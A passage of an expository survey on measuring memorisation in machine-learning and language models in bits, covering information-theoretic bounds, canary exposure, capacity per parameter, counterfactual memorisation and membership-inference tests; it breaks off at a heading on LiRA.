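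The proof relies on the learner having to finish the model before it receives the question. If a subgroup has only one record, each digit of that record is the only evidence about the corresponding digit of the reference string, and the question could be about any of them. Suppose the model's answers disagree with the record a fraction γ of the time when the record contains the relevant digit. By Fano's inequality, the model then leaves at most h(γ) bits per digit unknown, so it holds at least 1 − h(γ) bits per digit. Up to 1 − h(f) of that is information about the reference string, which conditioning on P removes. The remaining h(f) − h(γ) bits per digit describe copying errors, which the model keeps because the learner can't distinguish them from correct digits. A second record from the same subgroup would help the learner find some of the errors.

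A learner may have to memorise even records that will never be useful. Brown and colleagues describe a population in which half the records come from fairly common subgroups and half from subgroups so rare that they will almost certainly never reappear. Ignoring the very rare subgroups would barely reduce accuracy, but the learner doesn't know which ones they are, because a subgroup of either kind often supplies only one record.

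Memorisation is necessary because the learner does not know P. A learner that knew P could ignore the data and write down the best model, with I(X; M | P) = 0. The theorem also assumes that the subgroups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. A model of real text can learn a good deal about one rare topic from others. Where the assumptions hold, any method that limits I(X; M | P), such as strict DP, must lose some accuracy.

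### Whether anyone could extract the records

The theorem counts bits of information but does not show that anyone with a real computer could recover them. Suppose a program encrypts a random 8,000-bit record with a secret 128-bit key and publishes the ciphertext. The ciphertext carries at least 7,872 bits of information about the record, because only the key is missing, but if the cipher is good, nobody without the key could read the record in practice.

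Ordinary training does not encrypt anything, and Brown and colleagues tested how much an attacker could recover in practice. They used another task covered by their theory, in which the model must predict which subgroup a record belongs to. Each subgroup has fixed values for a small, random set of yes-or-no features, and the rest are random. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on 500 records from 500 subgroups, with 1,000 features per record, about 830 of them irrelevant. The attacker knew the label of a record that was the only one from its subgroup and could query the model for predicted probabilities.

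One attack starts from a random record and sets each feature in turn to whichever value gives the model higher confidence in the target label. It recovered all of the features from logistic regression and 94% from the neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. Another attack, which tests each feature on many random records, recovered 67% from logistic regression and 98% from the neural network.

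After about 750 updates in one training run, the neural network still misclassified nearly every fresh example from these subgroups, yet the attack already recovered almost 90% of the features. Test accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how much the network had stored. The experiment used synthetic data built to require memorisation, so it shows that extraction can be easy but not how often this happens with ordinary data.

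### More examples, less memorisation

Brown and colleagues' lower bound depends on subgroups with a single record. If the number of records rises from N to about N log N, almost no such subgroups remain and the bound becomes useless. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) analyses how the memorisation required changes as the number of examples grows.

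In the simplest task, the model must classify a point as belonging to a cluster or to the background. Both are normal distributions in d dimensions, but the cluster has an unknown centre. If there are a million dimensions and the centre accounts for 1% of the variance in each, one example is enough for accurate classification, because the weak evidence from each dimension adds up.

The model can learn about a fresh member of the cluster only through the training example, and the two are only weakly related. A strong data processing inequality implies that, in this setting, at most 1/10,000 of the information a model stores about the training example is also information about the fresh member. An error rate of 1% requires at least 6.5 bits about a fresh member, so the model must hold about 65,000 bits about the training example. At most 1% of this is information about the cluster's centre,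 so about 64,000 bits are memorisation.

With n examples, the minimum is 64,000/n bits, or 640 bits for a hundred examples. Averaging the examples removes some of their individual noise, so each stored dimension is more informative and the model can store fewer dimensions. Feldman and colleagues give a learner that averages the examples and keeps only about d/n of the d dimensions, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when n is well below √d.

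How quickly the required memorisation falls as examples are added depends on the task. When the features are binary and each is slightly biased towards a hidden value, the minimum memorisation again falls roughly as d/n at first. Once there are somewhat more than √d examples, a majority vote recovers every hidden value and almost no memorisation is needed. For Brown and colleagues' task with fixed features, each additional example cuts the minimum by a factor of about four. A learner can discard any feature on which the examples disagree, so the share of relevant features among those remaining doubles with each example. The number of features it has to store is inversely proportional to the square of that share.

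These results extend to populations with many clusters, where each cluster adds to the total memorisation according to how many examples it has. With k equally common clusters and about k log k records, the total is still about kd/log k bits for the slower tasks, although almost no cluster has only one record. But Feldman and colleagues note that in stochastic convex optimisation, a standard setting for studying training algorithms, natural algorithms with nearly optimal accuracy memorise on the order of d bits no matter how many examples they get.

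### Information without reconstruction

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that all these bits count as memorisation. Their survey covers two statistical definitions. One is Brown and colleagues' conditional information. Under the other, which Idan Attias and colleagues used in 2024, a training program memorises m of its n records if some attacker recognises a random training record with probability at least m/n while rarely mistaking a fresh record for a training record. By both definitions, the paired-digit release described in the first section memorises heavily, although an attacker can't extract a row from it without a list of candidates.

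Their own definition compares two probabilities. Nature draws a distribution from a prior that the attacker knows, and then draws a training set S from that distribution. The attacker sees the model trained on S and produces a guess z. The training program is "Bayesian extraction-safe" if

P(z matches S) ≤ e^ε · P(z matches T) + δ

where T is a fresh dataset from the same distribution. The comparison with T excludes generic content. If nearly every collection of images contains the Mona Lisa, producing the Mona Lisa doesn't count as a successful attack.

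Kaplan and colleagues apply this to a table of binary digits in which each column has its own unknown frequency of ones, and only the exact average of each column is released. Attias and colleagues had used the same kind of data to show that some problems can't be solved accurately without exposing many records to membership inference. But the averages reveal only the number of ones in each column, and every arrangement of those ones remains equally likely. With enough columns, an attacker who sees only the averages has almost no chance of matching any row to within 4% of its digits. The attacker may do better than chance by guessing the more common digit in each column, but that guess fits rows of a fresh dataset almost as well.

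The guarantee fails if the attacker has every row but one and can subtract them. For attackers with outside knowledge, Kaplan and colleagues therefore add noise to the averages and count an attack only if the recovered row was surprising enough given what the attacker knew. They measure how surprising the row was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, because an average over cases could hide what a particular piece of knowledge reveals.

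Suppose there are 10,000 columns, and the noise in each satisfies DP with ε = 0.01. The combined ε for all columns is 100, which gives almost no protection against membership inference. Reconstructing a typical row is still practically impossible. The row has about 7,200 bits of surprisal, even for someone who knows the frequencies of ones, and the release can reveal at most 144 bits. Even if the attacker's outside knowledge reduces the surprisal to a tenth, or 720 bits, the chance of guessing the row correctly is at most 2⁻⁵⁷⁶.

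A defender of information measures could reply that this proof is itself an argument about PMI, because it limits how many bits the release can add and compares that number with how many the attacker lacks. On this view, the paired digits show only that a leak of 50 bits about a 100-bit row is not a leak of 100. The 50 bits have still leaked, and they become valuable as soon as the attacker learns one digit of each pair or obtains a list, which a publisher can't predict.

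The new definition also requires more choices, including what counts as a match and how much prior knowledge disqualifies an attack. Kaplan and colleagues admit that their way of measuring prior knowledge is somewhat arbitrary. They also say that their definition does not define privacy, since an attacker may learn sensitive facts without reconstructing a record. For a hospital's patients, the presence of their records in the training data can itself be sensitive. The criticism is strongest when a number of bits is treated as the amount of text someone could extract, and much weaker when it is treated as a limit on what anyone could learn.

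The criticism mostly does not apply to Brown and colleagues' strongest result. In the task with reference strings, a model with close to the best accuracy holds nearly all the information in the records that are alone in their subgroup, rather than half of it, so an attacker with unlimited computing power has little left to guess.

### Membership information and provable tracing

In Steinke and Zakynthinou's scheme, a coin toss decides which record of each of n pairs goes into training. The scheme deals only with information about membership. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* works out how well an attacker can do when the model carries little information about the n tosses.

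Suppose that, with probability q, an attacker labels at least a share α of the training records as members. If the information the model carries about the tosses grows more slowly than n, then for any share β below α, the attacker also labels more than a share β of the unused records as members, with probability at least q minus a term that vanishes as n grows. An attacker can therefore reliably identify many members while mislabelling few unused records only if the model carries membership information in proportion to n.

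The proof uses a change-of-measure inequality, which limits the probability of an event in the real world by its probability in an imaginary world where the model is independent of the tosses. Let p be the attacker's chance of guessing all but at most b tosses correctly, and let p₀ be the chance of doing so by pure luck. If I is the information in nats, then for every c > 0,

p ≤ ( I + ln(1 + p₀(e^c − 1)) ) / c

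With 100 pairs, the chance of guessing at least 75 tosses correctly by luck is about 0.00003%. If the model carries 5 bits of information about the tosses, the best choice of c limits the attacker's chance to at most 27%. With 10 bits, the limit is about one half. A release can reach these limits if it usually reveals little about the tosses but sometimes reveals most of them.

A limit on individual outcomes is much stronger than a limit on the average. A bound on approximate max-information, a measure related to DP, ensures that no event is more than γ times as probable as in the imaginary world, apart from an allowance τ. The attacker's chance is then at most γp₀ + τ. For γ = 1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits, this is about 0.03% plus τ, compared with one half when the 10-bit limit applies only to the average.

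## Experiments that count memorised bits in language models

Neither exact calculation nor exhaustive retraining is feasible for a language model, so researchers who count memorised bits start from the probability that the trained model assigns to a piece of text. Random text is the most informative because its probability before training is known exactly.

### Planted secrets

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted random strings, which they call canaries, into the training data of language models. One was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked all one billion nine-digit versions of this sentence by the probability that the model gave them. The exposure of a canary is

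exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If there are 16 possible codes and the true one ranks second, its exposure is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. An attacker who tries the codes in the model's order succeeds on the second guess, while trying them in random order would take 8.5 guesses on average.

If an observer learns only that the true code is one of the model's top two and considers both equally likely, the true code's probability rises from 1/16 to 1/2, and the PMI equals the exposure of 3 bits. But a rank doesn't show how far apart the candidates' probabilities are. If the model gives the top code a 90% chance and the true code 5%, an observer who adopts these probabilities considers the true code slightly less likely than before, so the PMI is −0.32 bits, although the exposure is still 3 bits.

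Exposure also can't be negative, so its average is above zero even for strings that weren't in the training data. With many candidates, this average is 1.44 bits, and one such string in 1,024 reaches 10 bits by chance.

The canary above ranked first among the billion candidates, so it has the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. The model could encode the sentence in 14.6 bits, compared with 18.6 for the runner-up. Nine random digits normally take 29.9 bits, so the model saved at least 15.3 bits on this canary, and possibly not many more. Exposure depends only on the canary's rank, while the saving depends on the probability the model gives it. An attacker who can rank every candidate would find the digits at once, but one who just lets the model generate text would probably fail, because the model's most probable first digit was 0.

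High exposure predicted extraction. In models with about a billion candidates, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 bits, and never when it was below 31. Estimates can exceed the true maximum because they extrapolate from a curve fitted to a sample of candidates. They also trained models on individual Enron employees' emails, which contained real credit card and social security numbers, and extracted three of the ten secrets they tested.

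Memorisation depended heavily on how often the model saw the canary relative to the rest of the training data. A small model trained with repeated passes over 5 megabytes of financial news fully memorised a canary that occurred once in the text. Google's Smart Compose, which was trained on billions of word sequences, reached an exposure of only 10 bits for a canary inserted 10,000 times.

Training with differential privacy removed nearly all the exposure, even with very weak guarantees. At ε = 1 billion, which permits practically anything, the estimated exposure was 2.8 bits, compared with 31 for ordinary training. An unseen string would reach 2.8 bits about one time in seven. Measured exposure can therefore be far below what the guarantee allows. But this result comes from one canary in one model, so it doesn't establish a limit for other records.

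The size of the candidate set determines the highest possible exposure, which makes scores for different kinds of secret hard to compare. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) addresses this problem in models that predict people's movements, where the set of plausible alternatives differs for each journey. It adds a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the set.

### Code lengths for a single record

Most training text isn't drawn from a known set of equally likely alternatives. Morris and colleagues wanted a measure that works for any single record and any single trained model, without the averaging over datasets that mutual information requires. They replaced the entropy of a random variable with the Kolmogorov complexity of a particular string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

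No algorithm can compute this length in general, but a language model provides an upper limit. A standard compression method, arithmetic coding, can write a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits if both sender and receiver have the model that supplies p. Morris and colleagues compare the cost of the record when the receiver has only a reference model with the cost when the receiver also has the trained model and can use whichever code is shorter:

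memorised bits = log₂ max{ p(x | trained), p(x | reference) } − log₂ p(x | reference)

If a record takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the score is 50. If it takes 230 bits with the trained model, the receiver uses the reference and the score is zero.

Unintended memorisation is what a model has learned about its particular training data, as opposed to generalisation, which is what it has learned about the source of that data. Brown and colleagues drew a similar distinction by conditioning on the true distribution, but the definition here uses a reference model instead.

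Without the maximum, the formula would be log p(x | trained) − log p(x | reference). This is the shortcut for conditional PMI in a Bayesian model, if the reference gives the record the same probability as the Bayesian model would given only the other records. Ordinary training doesn't produce a draw from the posterior, and the reference is usually just another language model, so for real networks the score only estimates the PMI. The estimate can be too high or too low because it subtracts one upper limit from another.

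Taking the maximum also inflates the total. Suppose the trained model has memorised nothing, and its code lengths differ from the reference's by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 bits. Half the records then score above zero, and if the differences follow a normal distribution, the average score is about 4 bits. Over a million records, this adds up to about 4 million bits of apparent memorisation. Scoring unseen records in the same way reveals the error.

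### Random strings

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of 64 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text), with each token drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits and has a reference probability of exactly 2⁻⁷⁰⁴. Random strings have no patterns to generalise from, so a model that encodes a training string in fewer than 704 bits must have stored information about that string.

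The total number of memorised bits grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can hold about 5,100 complete strings. If it trains on 100,000 strings and fills its capacity, it holds an average of 36 bits, or 5%, of each string.

A string that scores 36 bits is almost certainly a member of the training data, even though an attacker who wanted to reconstruct it would still lack 668 bits. The ratio of the model's probability to 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ averages exactly 1 over all possible strings, so an unseen string scores m bits or more with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵐ.

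Morris and colleagues also doubled parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits. Capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored nothing that helped the model predict the strings.

These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the parameters that store the most, and longer training could store more. The score also counts only information that shows up in the model's predictions. For example, a programmer could hide a file in the last digits of the parameters without changing the score.

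*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same kind of strings. A model with 2.2 million parameters reached 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and was still rising slowly. The last figure agrees well with the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. Unseen strings scored below 0.25 bits each, so nearly all the measured bits were specific to the training strings.

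These experiments focused on LoRA adapters, small sets of additional weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share separately. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their size and position. At about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 2.03 bits per parameter, while one on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, stored 3.06.

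The experiment partly measures how easily a network can express what it has stored. An adapter on a randomly initialised model seemed to hold only 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen output layer could not assign any token a probability above about 2%, however much the adapter had learned. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number to scale the outputs, the figure rose to 3.23.

Setting negative scores to zero also hides some learning. Before training on the random strings, one of the pretrained models needed 1,068 bits for a string, because it assigned more probability to ordinary language. An adapter that cut this to 750 bits would have learned a good deal about the string but still score zero, because only lengths below 704 bits count. When the dataset was several times larger than an adapter could hold, sometimes every string stayed above 704 bits and the total measurement was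 zero.

### Bits per parameter in other experiments

Experiments with other training data have found different capacities. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented facts. The models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye adapted Morris and colleagues' method to small models that memorised one random answer per question, and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter.

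| Experiment | Material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit and 32-bit parameters | Random strings | 3.51 and 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on a small model | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 and 100 exposures | Invented facts | 2 and 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers | 0.785 |

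The spread in these estimates matters when people use one as a constant. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they have memorised, assuming a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that held 10 billion bits of facts would have 5 billion parameters at 2 bits each and about 2.8 billion at 3.6.

All these models also saw their training data far more often than a large language model sees most of its training text. Tan and colleagues trained one adapter on a set of 4,096 strings for about 32,000 passes. Multiplying a commercial model's parameter count by 3.6 therefore gives a rough idea of how many bits it could store after very long training on random data, but little information about how many it did store.

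Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store more than 4 million bits, but after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, it held about 193 bits specific to those problems. After a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, it held about 57 bits, with the same accuracy.

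### Ordinary text and the choice of reference

With ordinary text, a model can shorten its code for a training passage by learning the language as well as by storing the passage. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on 64-token passages of web text, with duplicates removed. Their usual reference was a model of the same size trained on the whole collection. They also used what they call an oracle, the model that predicts the text best, which may be much larger.

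With small datasets, the results resembled those for random strings. The total amount the models memorised grew with the dataset until they reached their capacity, then fell. A model that can't store every passage lowers its loss further by learning patterns that many passages share, and those patterns also help on text it hasn't seen.

The number of bits that count as memorised depends on the reference the model is compared with. In an invented example, a 20-token note about a patient is written with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Encoding the note takes 312 bits if every token is equally likely, 100 bits with a general language model, 60 with a model trained on other patients' notes, and 45 with the model being tested. Subtracting 45 from each of the first three figures gives scores of 267, 55 and 15 bits. The first score includes what the model learned about English, the second includes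 what it learned about how doctors write, and only the third comes close to what it learned about this patient.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, point out that most memorisation scores, whatever they are called, compare a model with a reference in this way. They split a dataset at random into halves, train one model on each in the same way, and use each model as the reference for the other. Without the maximum, the score averaged over the records and the random split equals the model's loss on fresh text minus its loss on training text, because the reference was not trained on the records being scored. If a model's loss is 3.1 bits per token on fresh text and 3.0 on training text, it has memorised an average of 6.4 bits per 64-token passage by this measure.

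The reference model that Morris and colleagues usually use has also seen the training passages, so anything that both models have stored about a passage cancels out. A large reference model may cancel out more, because it predicts text better in general and can store more of it.

The order of the scores can be more stable than their values. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested three reference models that had not seen the sequences: a matched model, one with a different random start and one trained on separate data. With each reference, the scores perfectly separated memorised sequences from the others. This small controlled test is better evidence that the score can find memorised text than that any particular number of bits is correct.

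### Extraction from large datasets

Morris and colleagues also gave models the beginning of a passage and checked whether they could complete it. Models trained on small datasets completed almost every training passage. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that, with a large enough deduplicated dataset, all successful completions of training passages are due to generalisation.

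Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, think this claim is too strong. They object that Morris and colleagues removed exact duplicates of training passages from the unseen text but left near-copies. A model trained on a near-copy of a test passage has in effect seen the passage, which would raise the success rate on the unseen text and make memorisation look like generalisation.

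They agree that completing a training passage proves nothing by itself, and propose comparing the model's success rate on training passages with its rate on similar passages it can't have seen. On Wikipedia, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of later ones. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore successes of the kind the model would also have had on unseen text.

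For whole books, Cooper and colleagues set the threshold for memorisation from a comparable book outside the training data. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a 50-token passage could count as memorised at a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷. That is a code length of 90 bits, or 1.8 bits per token, which is very short for prose, but the model is still extremely unlikely to produce the passage. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorised text that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

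### A law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well a simple attack can tell training passages from unseen ones. The attack calls a passage a member if the model's loss on it is low enough. They measure success by the F1 score, which combines the share of members that the attack finds with the share of its "member" answers that are right. The fitted law is

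F1 = ½ ( 1 + 1.34 σ( −0.034 ( r − 33.14 ) ) )

where σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In the paper, r is the model's capacity divided by the size of the dataset. This must be a slip, because with these constants an endless dataset would give an F1 score of about 1. If r is the size of the dataset divided by the capacity, the score falls from about 1 to 0.5 as the dataset grows, which is what the experiments found.

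They tested the law on two larger models by choosing datasets for which it predicted scores of 55%, 75% and 95%. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the datasets had about 171 million, 77 million and 19 million passages, and the observed scores were 54.6%, 71.1% and 95.9%. The smaller model, with 124 million parameters, scored 65.7% where the law predicted 75%.

At the middle point, the law's predictions were off by 3.9 points for one model and 9.3 for the other, although Morris and colleagues describe the predictions as generally within 1.5 points. The curve is steep there, so a small error in the estimated capacity changes the prediction a lot. The law gets the overall trend right at both ends but is a poor guide to how exposed a model is in between.

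Low F1 scores are also less impressive than they look, because an attacker who labels every example a member scores 67 on an even mix of members and non-members. The attack scored lower than that on the smaller model at the middle point.

The dataset with a predicted score of 55 had about seven tokens per parameter. Many current language models have trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, and the law predicts that the attack does no better than chance on them. This prediction applies to one attack on an average passage. The next section covers stronger attacks that compare a model with others trained with and without the record.

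### Rare and repeated records

An average number of bits per record can hide a few records that leak far more than the rest, and Morris and colleagues found signs of this. In a model trained on more text than it could store, passages with rare words were memorised most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

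Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for the same effect in models fine-tuned on invented job applications. Most of the questions could be answered from the application. A few were about the applicant's favourite number, which was random and not in the text, so the model could only memorise it. The model memorised these numbers more strongly when questions about them were rare among easy ones. Stopping training when the loss on fresh text was lowest prevented much of the memorisation, but it helped least with rare details that are hard to predict, because they hardly affect the average loss. Names, telephone numbers and diagnoses are often details of this kind.

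The same paper cites an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack to infer who was in the training data barely beat chance across all patients. The attack was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

Repetition also affects memorisation, but Morris and colleagues had removed repeated text from their data. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models reproduce more of their training text when it is duplicated more often, when the model is larger and when the prompt is longer. *Position* (2026) reviews later evidence that most sequences leave no detectable trace in large models and that verbatim memorisation requires substantial repetition.

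Tan and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by planting random eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each, in the data for supervised fine-tuning. After three passes over the data, the adapter held an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. A gain of 4.5 bits makes the true number about 23 times as probable as before, which wouldn't help an attacker choose among 90 million candidates. At 23.8 bits, only 2.6 bits are missing, so the model would produce the number about one time in six.

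By the same measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stored none of these secrets. It never produced any of the eight-digit numbers by chance, so it never got a reward for one. But on the addition problems, it often produced the right answer and stored some information about the training examples.

### Delayed generalisation

In their 2025 abstract, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins once a model's capacity is full. The word usually means that a model fits its training data perfectly but learns to answer new questions only much later. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the figure of 3.6 bits and the shift from memorisation to generalisation, but its abstract no longer mentions grokking.

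Song and Ye tested how capacity relates to the delay. They trained small models on half of all possible questions in division modulo a prime number p, where numbers wrap round to 0 after p − 1. For p = 113, memorising the training answers would take about 43,000 bits, so at 0.785 bits per parameter, a model with about 55,000 parameters has enough capacity.

Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training data learned the general rule straight away. The delay appeared consistently only in larger models, at a size that correlated with the point where memorising became faster than finding the rule.

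To compare the two speeds, Song and Ye also timed how long models took to memorise random answers with the same number of bits. Over the range they tested, the number of passes through the data was roughly

12.07 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. A dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. Larger models therefore memorise the same data much faster, and with limited training, whether a model memorises something can depend on speed long before it runs out of room. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size that they tried showed the delay in every run.

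### Noisy labels

Wrong labels are another case where researchers know exactly what a model could only have learned by memorising. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels at random. Their own measure of memorisation is the mutual information between the classifier's prediction and the noisy label, given the true digit. If 40% of the labels are wrong and all nine wrong digits are equally likely, complete memorisation amounts to 2.24 bits per image.

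Conditioning on the true digit has the same purpose as Morris and colleagues' reference model, since it removes what a classifier could have learned without memorising individual labels. The measure uses predictions instead of parameters. Because it averages over the whole training set, it can't show which labels the classifier memorised.

Across 89 training runs, the score rose on the training images as the classifiers began to repeat the wrong labels. It stayed near zero on other images with newly drawn noise, as it should. The score on the training images was close to a lower limit that Baygorrea and Gomes calculated from the training accuracies with Fano's inequality, so in these runs counting bits added little to what the accuracies already showed.

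A classifier could in principle reveal every wrong label without ever repeating one, by always predicting the digit after the noisy label. When Baygorrea and Gomes made all the training labels wrong, their classifiers revealed the true digits in a similar way. Accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the classifiers had learned to recognise each digit and avoid predicting it.

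## Experiments that train with and without a record

A reference model only approximates what a model would have predicted without a particular record. A more direct method is to train some models with the record and others without it, then compare them.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a record as

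average performance on the record of models trained with it − average performance on the record of models trained without it

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" applies Vitaly Feldman's definition from the first section to ordinary text. Training separate models for each of two million documents would be impractical, so the experiment used 400 models, each trained on a random quarter of the collection. About 100 of them were trained on any given document and about 300 weren't, so comparing the two groups gave a score for every document.

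The experiments measured performance as the share of tokens for which the model's top guess was right. In a collection of news articles, a press notice written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models trained without it. Recipes and pages in several languages also scored highly. A notice about stock options scored only 0.036, because the models trained without it were still trained on many others built on the same template. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models trained on them couldn't predict them. All the models made 60 passes over their data, and accuracy on unseen text began to fall after about five, so the scores are probably much higher than they would be for a model trained on each document once.

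Counting correct guesses also misses some information. Suppose training on a telephone number raises the model's probability for one correct digit from 10% to 30%, while a wrong digit stays at 40%. The top guess is still wrong, so this digit adds nothing to the score, although an observer has gained 1.58 bits about it.

Using log-probability as the measure of performance fixes this and brings the score close to conditional PMI. For a model released as one posterior draw, the two quantities are

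counterfactual score = average of log p(x | θ) with x − average of log p(x | θ) without x

average conditional PMI = average of log p(x | θ) with x − log( average of p(x | θ) without x )

The counterfactual score and the average conditional PMI differ only in whether we average before or after taking the logarithm. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the counterfactual score is never below the average conditional PMI. In the example with ten normally distributed numbers, the counterfactual score for a record of 5 is 3.1 bits and the average conditional PMI is 1.49 bits. For a record of 1, they are 0.13 and 0.06 bits.

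Training on random subsets creates a larger discrepancy. Suppose a text has one near-copy elsewhere in the collection. Models trained on the text need 15 bits to encode it, models trained on only the copy need 20, and models trained on neither need 100. When each model gets a random quarter of the data, three-quarters of the models without the text also lack the copy. Models without the text therefore need 80 bits on average, and the counterfactual score is 65 bits. But for a model trained on the whole collection, removing the text would lengthen its encoding by only 5 bits, because the copy would remain in the training data. Counterfactual memorisation therefore measures a text's effect when training on a random subset, and can greatly overstate how exposed a text with one or two duplicates is in the finished model.

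### A cheaper metric from 2026

Hundreds of training runs are out of the question for a large language model. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. They split a training text into a prefix and a suffix and count it as memorised if it meets two conditions:

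- The model gives the suffix a high enough probability after its own prefix, P(s | p).
- The ratio P(s | p) / P(s) is also high enough, where P(s) is the average probability of the suffix after thousands of other prefixes from the training data.

The ratio is meant to exclude common phrases. A model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", but it also gives that name a fairly high probability in many other contexts.

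Tiwari and colleagues compared the logarithm of this ratio with the log-probability version of counterfactual memorisation on 50 Wikipedia passages, retraining a small model without each passage in turn, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then applied the metric to the OPT and Llama models, which they couldn't retrain. For the largest of these models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. Even among sequences that occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

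The logarithm of P(s | p) / P(s) is a pointwise mutual information between two pieces of text under a single model. It doesn't compare that model with one that never saw the record, so it can count generalisation as memorisation. For example, the answer to the request for 2¹⁰⁰ from the first section almost never follows a random prefix, so the ratio is enormous, and the metric counts the answer as memorised even if the model worked it out. Counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero, since a model trained without the example could answer too. The metric can also understate memorisation, because seeing a suffix in training can raise its probability after every prefix. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is why their ratio levels off for the most memorised passages, and they recommend the metric for ranking rather than as a calibrated amount.

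The metric can remove common phrases from a list of suspected memorised passages with little computation. The figure of 55% to 90% depends on the ratio's threshold, which was set separately for each model using a sample of easily predicted text.

### Membership inference as a likelihood-ratio test

Instead of measuring how much a record changed a model, an attacker may only want to decide whether it was in the training data. The attacker has a model θ and a record x, and compares two hypotheses using the likelihood ratio

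p(θ | trained with x) / p(θ | trained without x)

The best statistic for the attacker is the ratio of a model's probability with x in the training data to its probability without x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, says that no other statistic gives a higher true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate. To see why, suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1% and must choose in advance which models to answer "member" for. Each model added to the list raises the false-positive rate by its probability without x and the true-positive rate by its probability with x. The attacker therefore gets the highest true-positive rate by adding models from the highest ratio down until the false-positive rate reaches 1%.

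Taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. The log-ratio is the record's conditional PMI, with the record left out of the denominator rather than replaced. Conditional PMI is therefore the best possible test statistic for an attacker who knows the other records.

In the ten-number example, an outlier of 5 had a conditional PMI of 1.56 bits when the released draw fell at the centre of the posterior, which is a likelihood ratio of 2^1.56, or 2.95. If the prior probability of membership was 0.5, the draw raises it to 2.95 / 3.95, or 0.75. The PMI between membership and the draw is then log₂(0.75 / 0.5), or 0.58 bits.

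The conversion becomes less informative for larger values. From even odds, the probability of membership is already 0.999 at 10 bits and rises only to 0.999999 at 20 bits. Yet an attacker trying to reconstruct the record is about a thousand times more likely to succeed with 20 bits than with 10.

In this example, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best possible test identifies the outlier of 5 as a member in about 4% of training runs and a record of 1 in less than 0.2%. The model contains too little information about these records for any attack to do better.

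### LiRA

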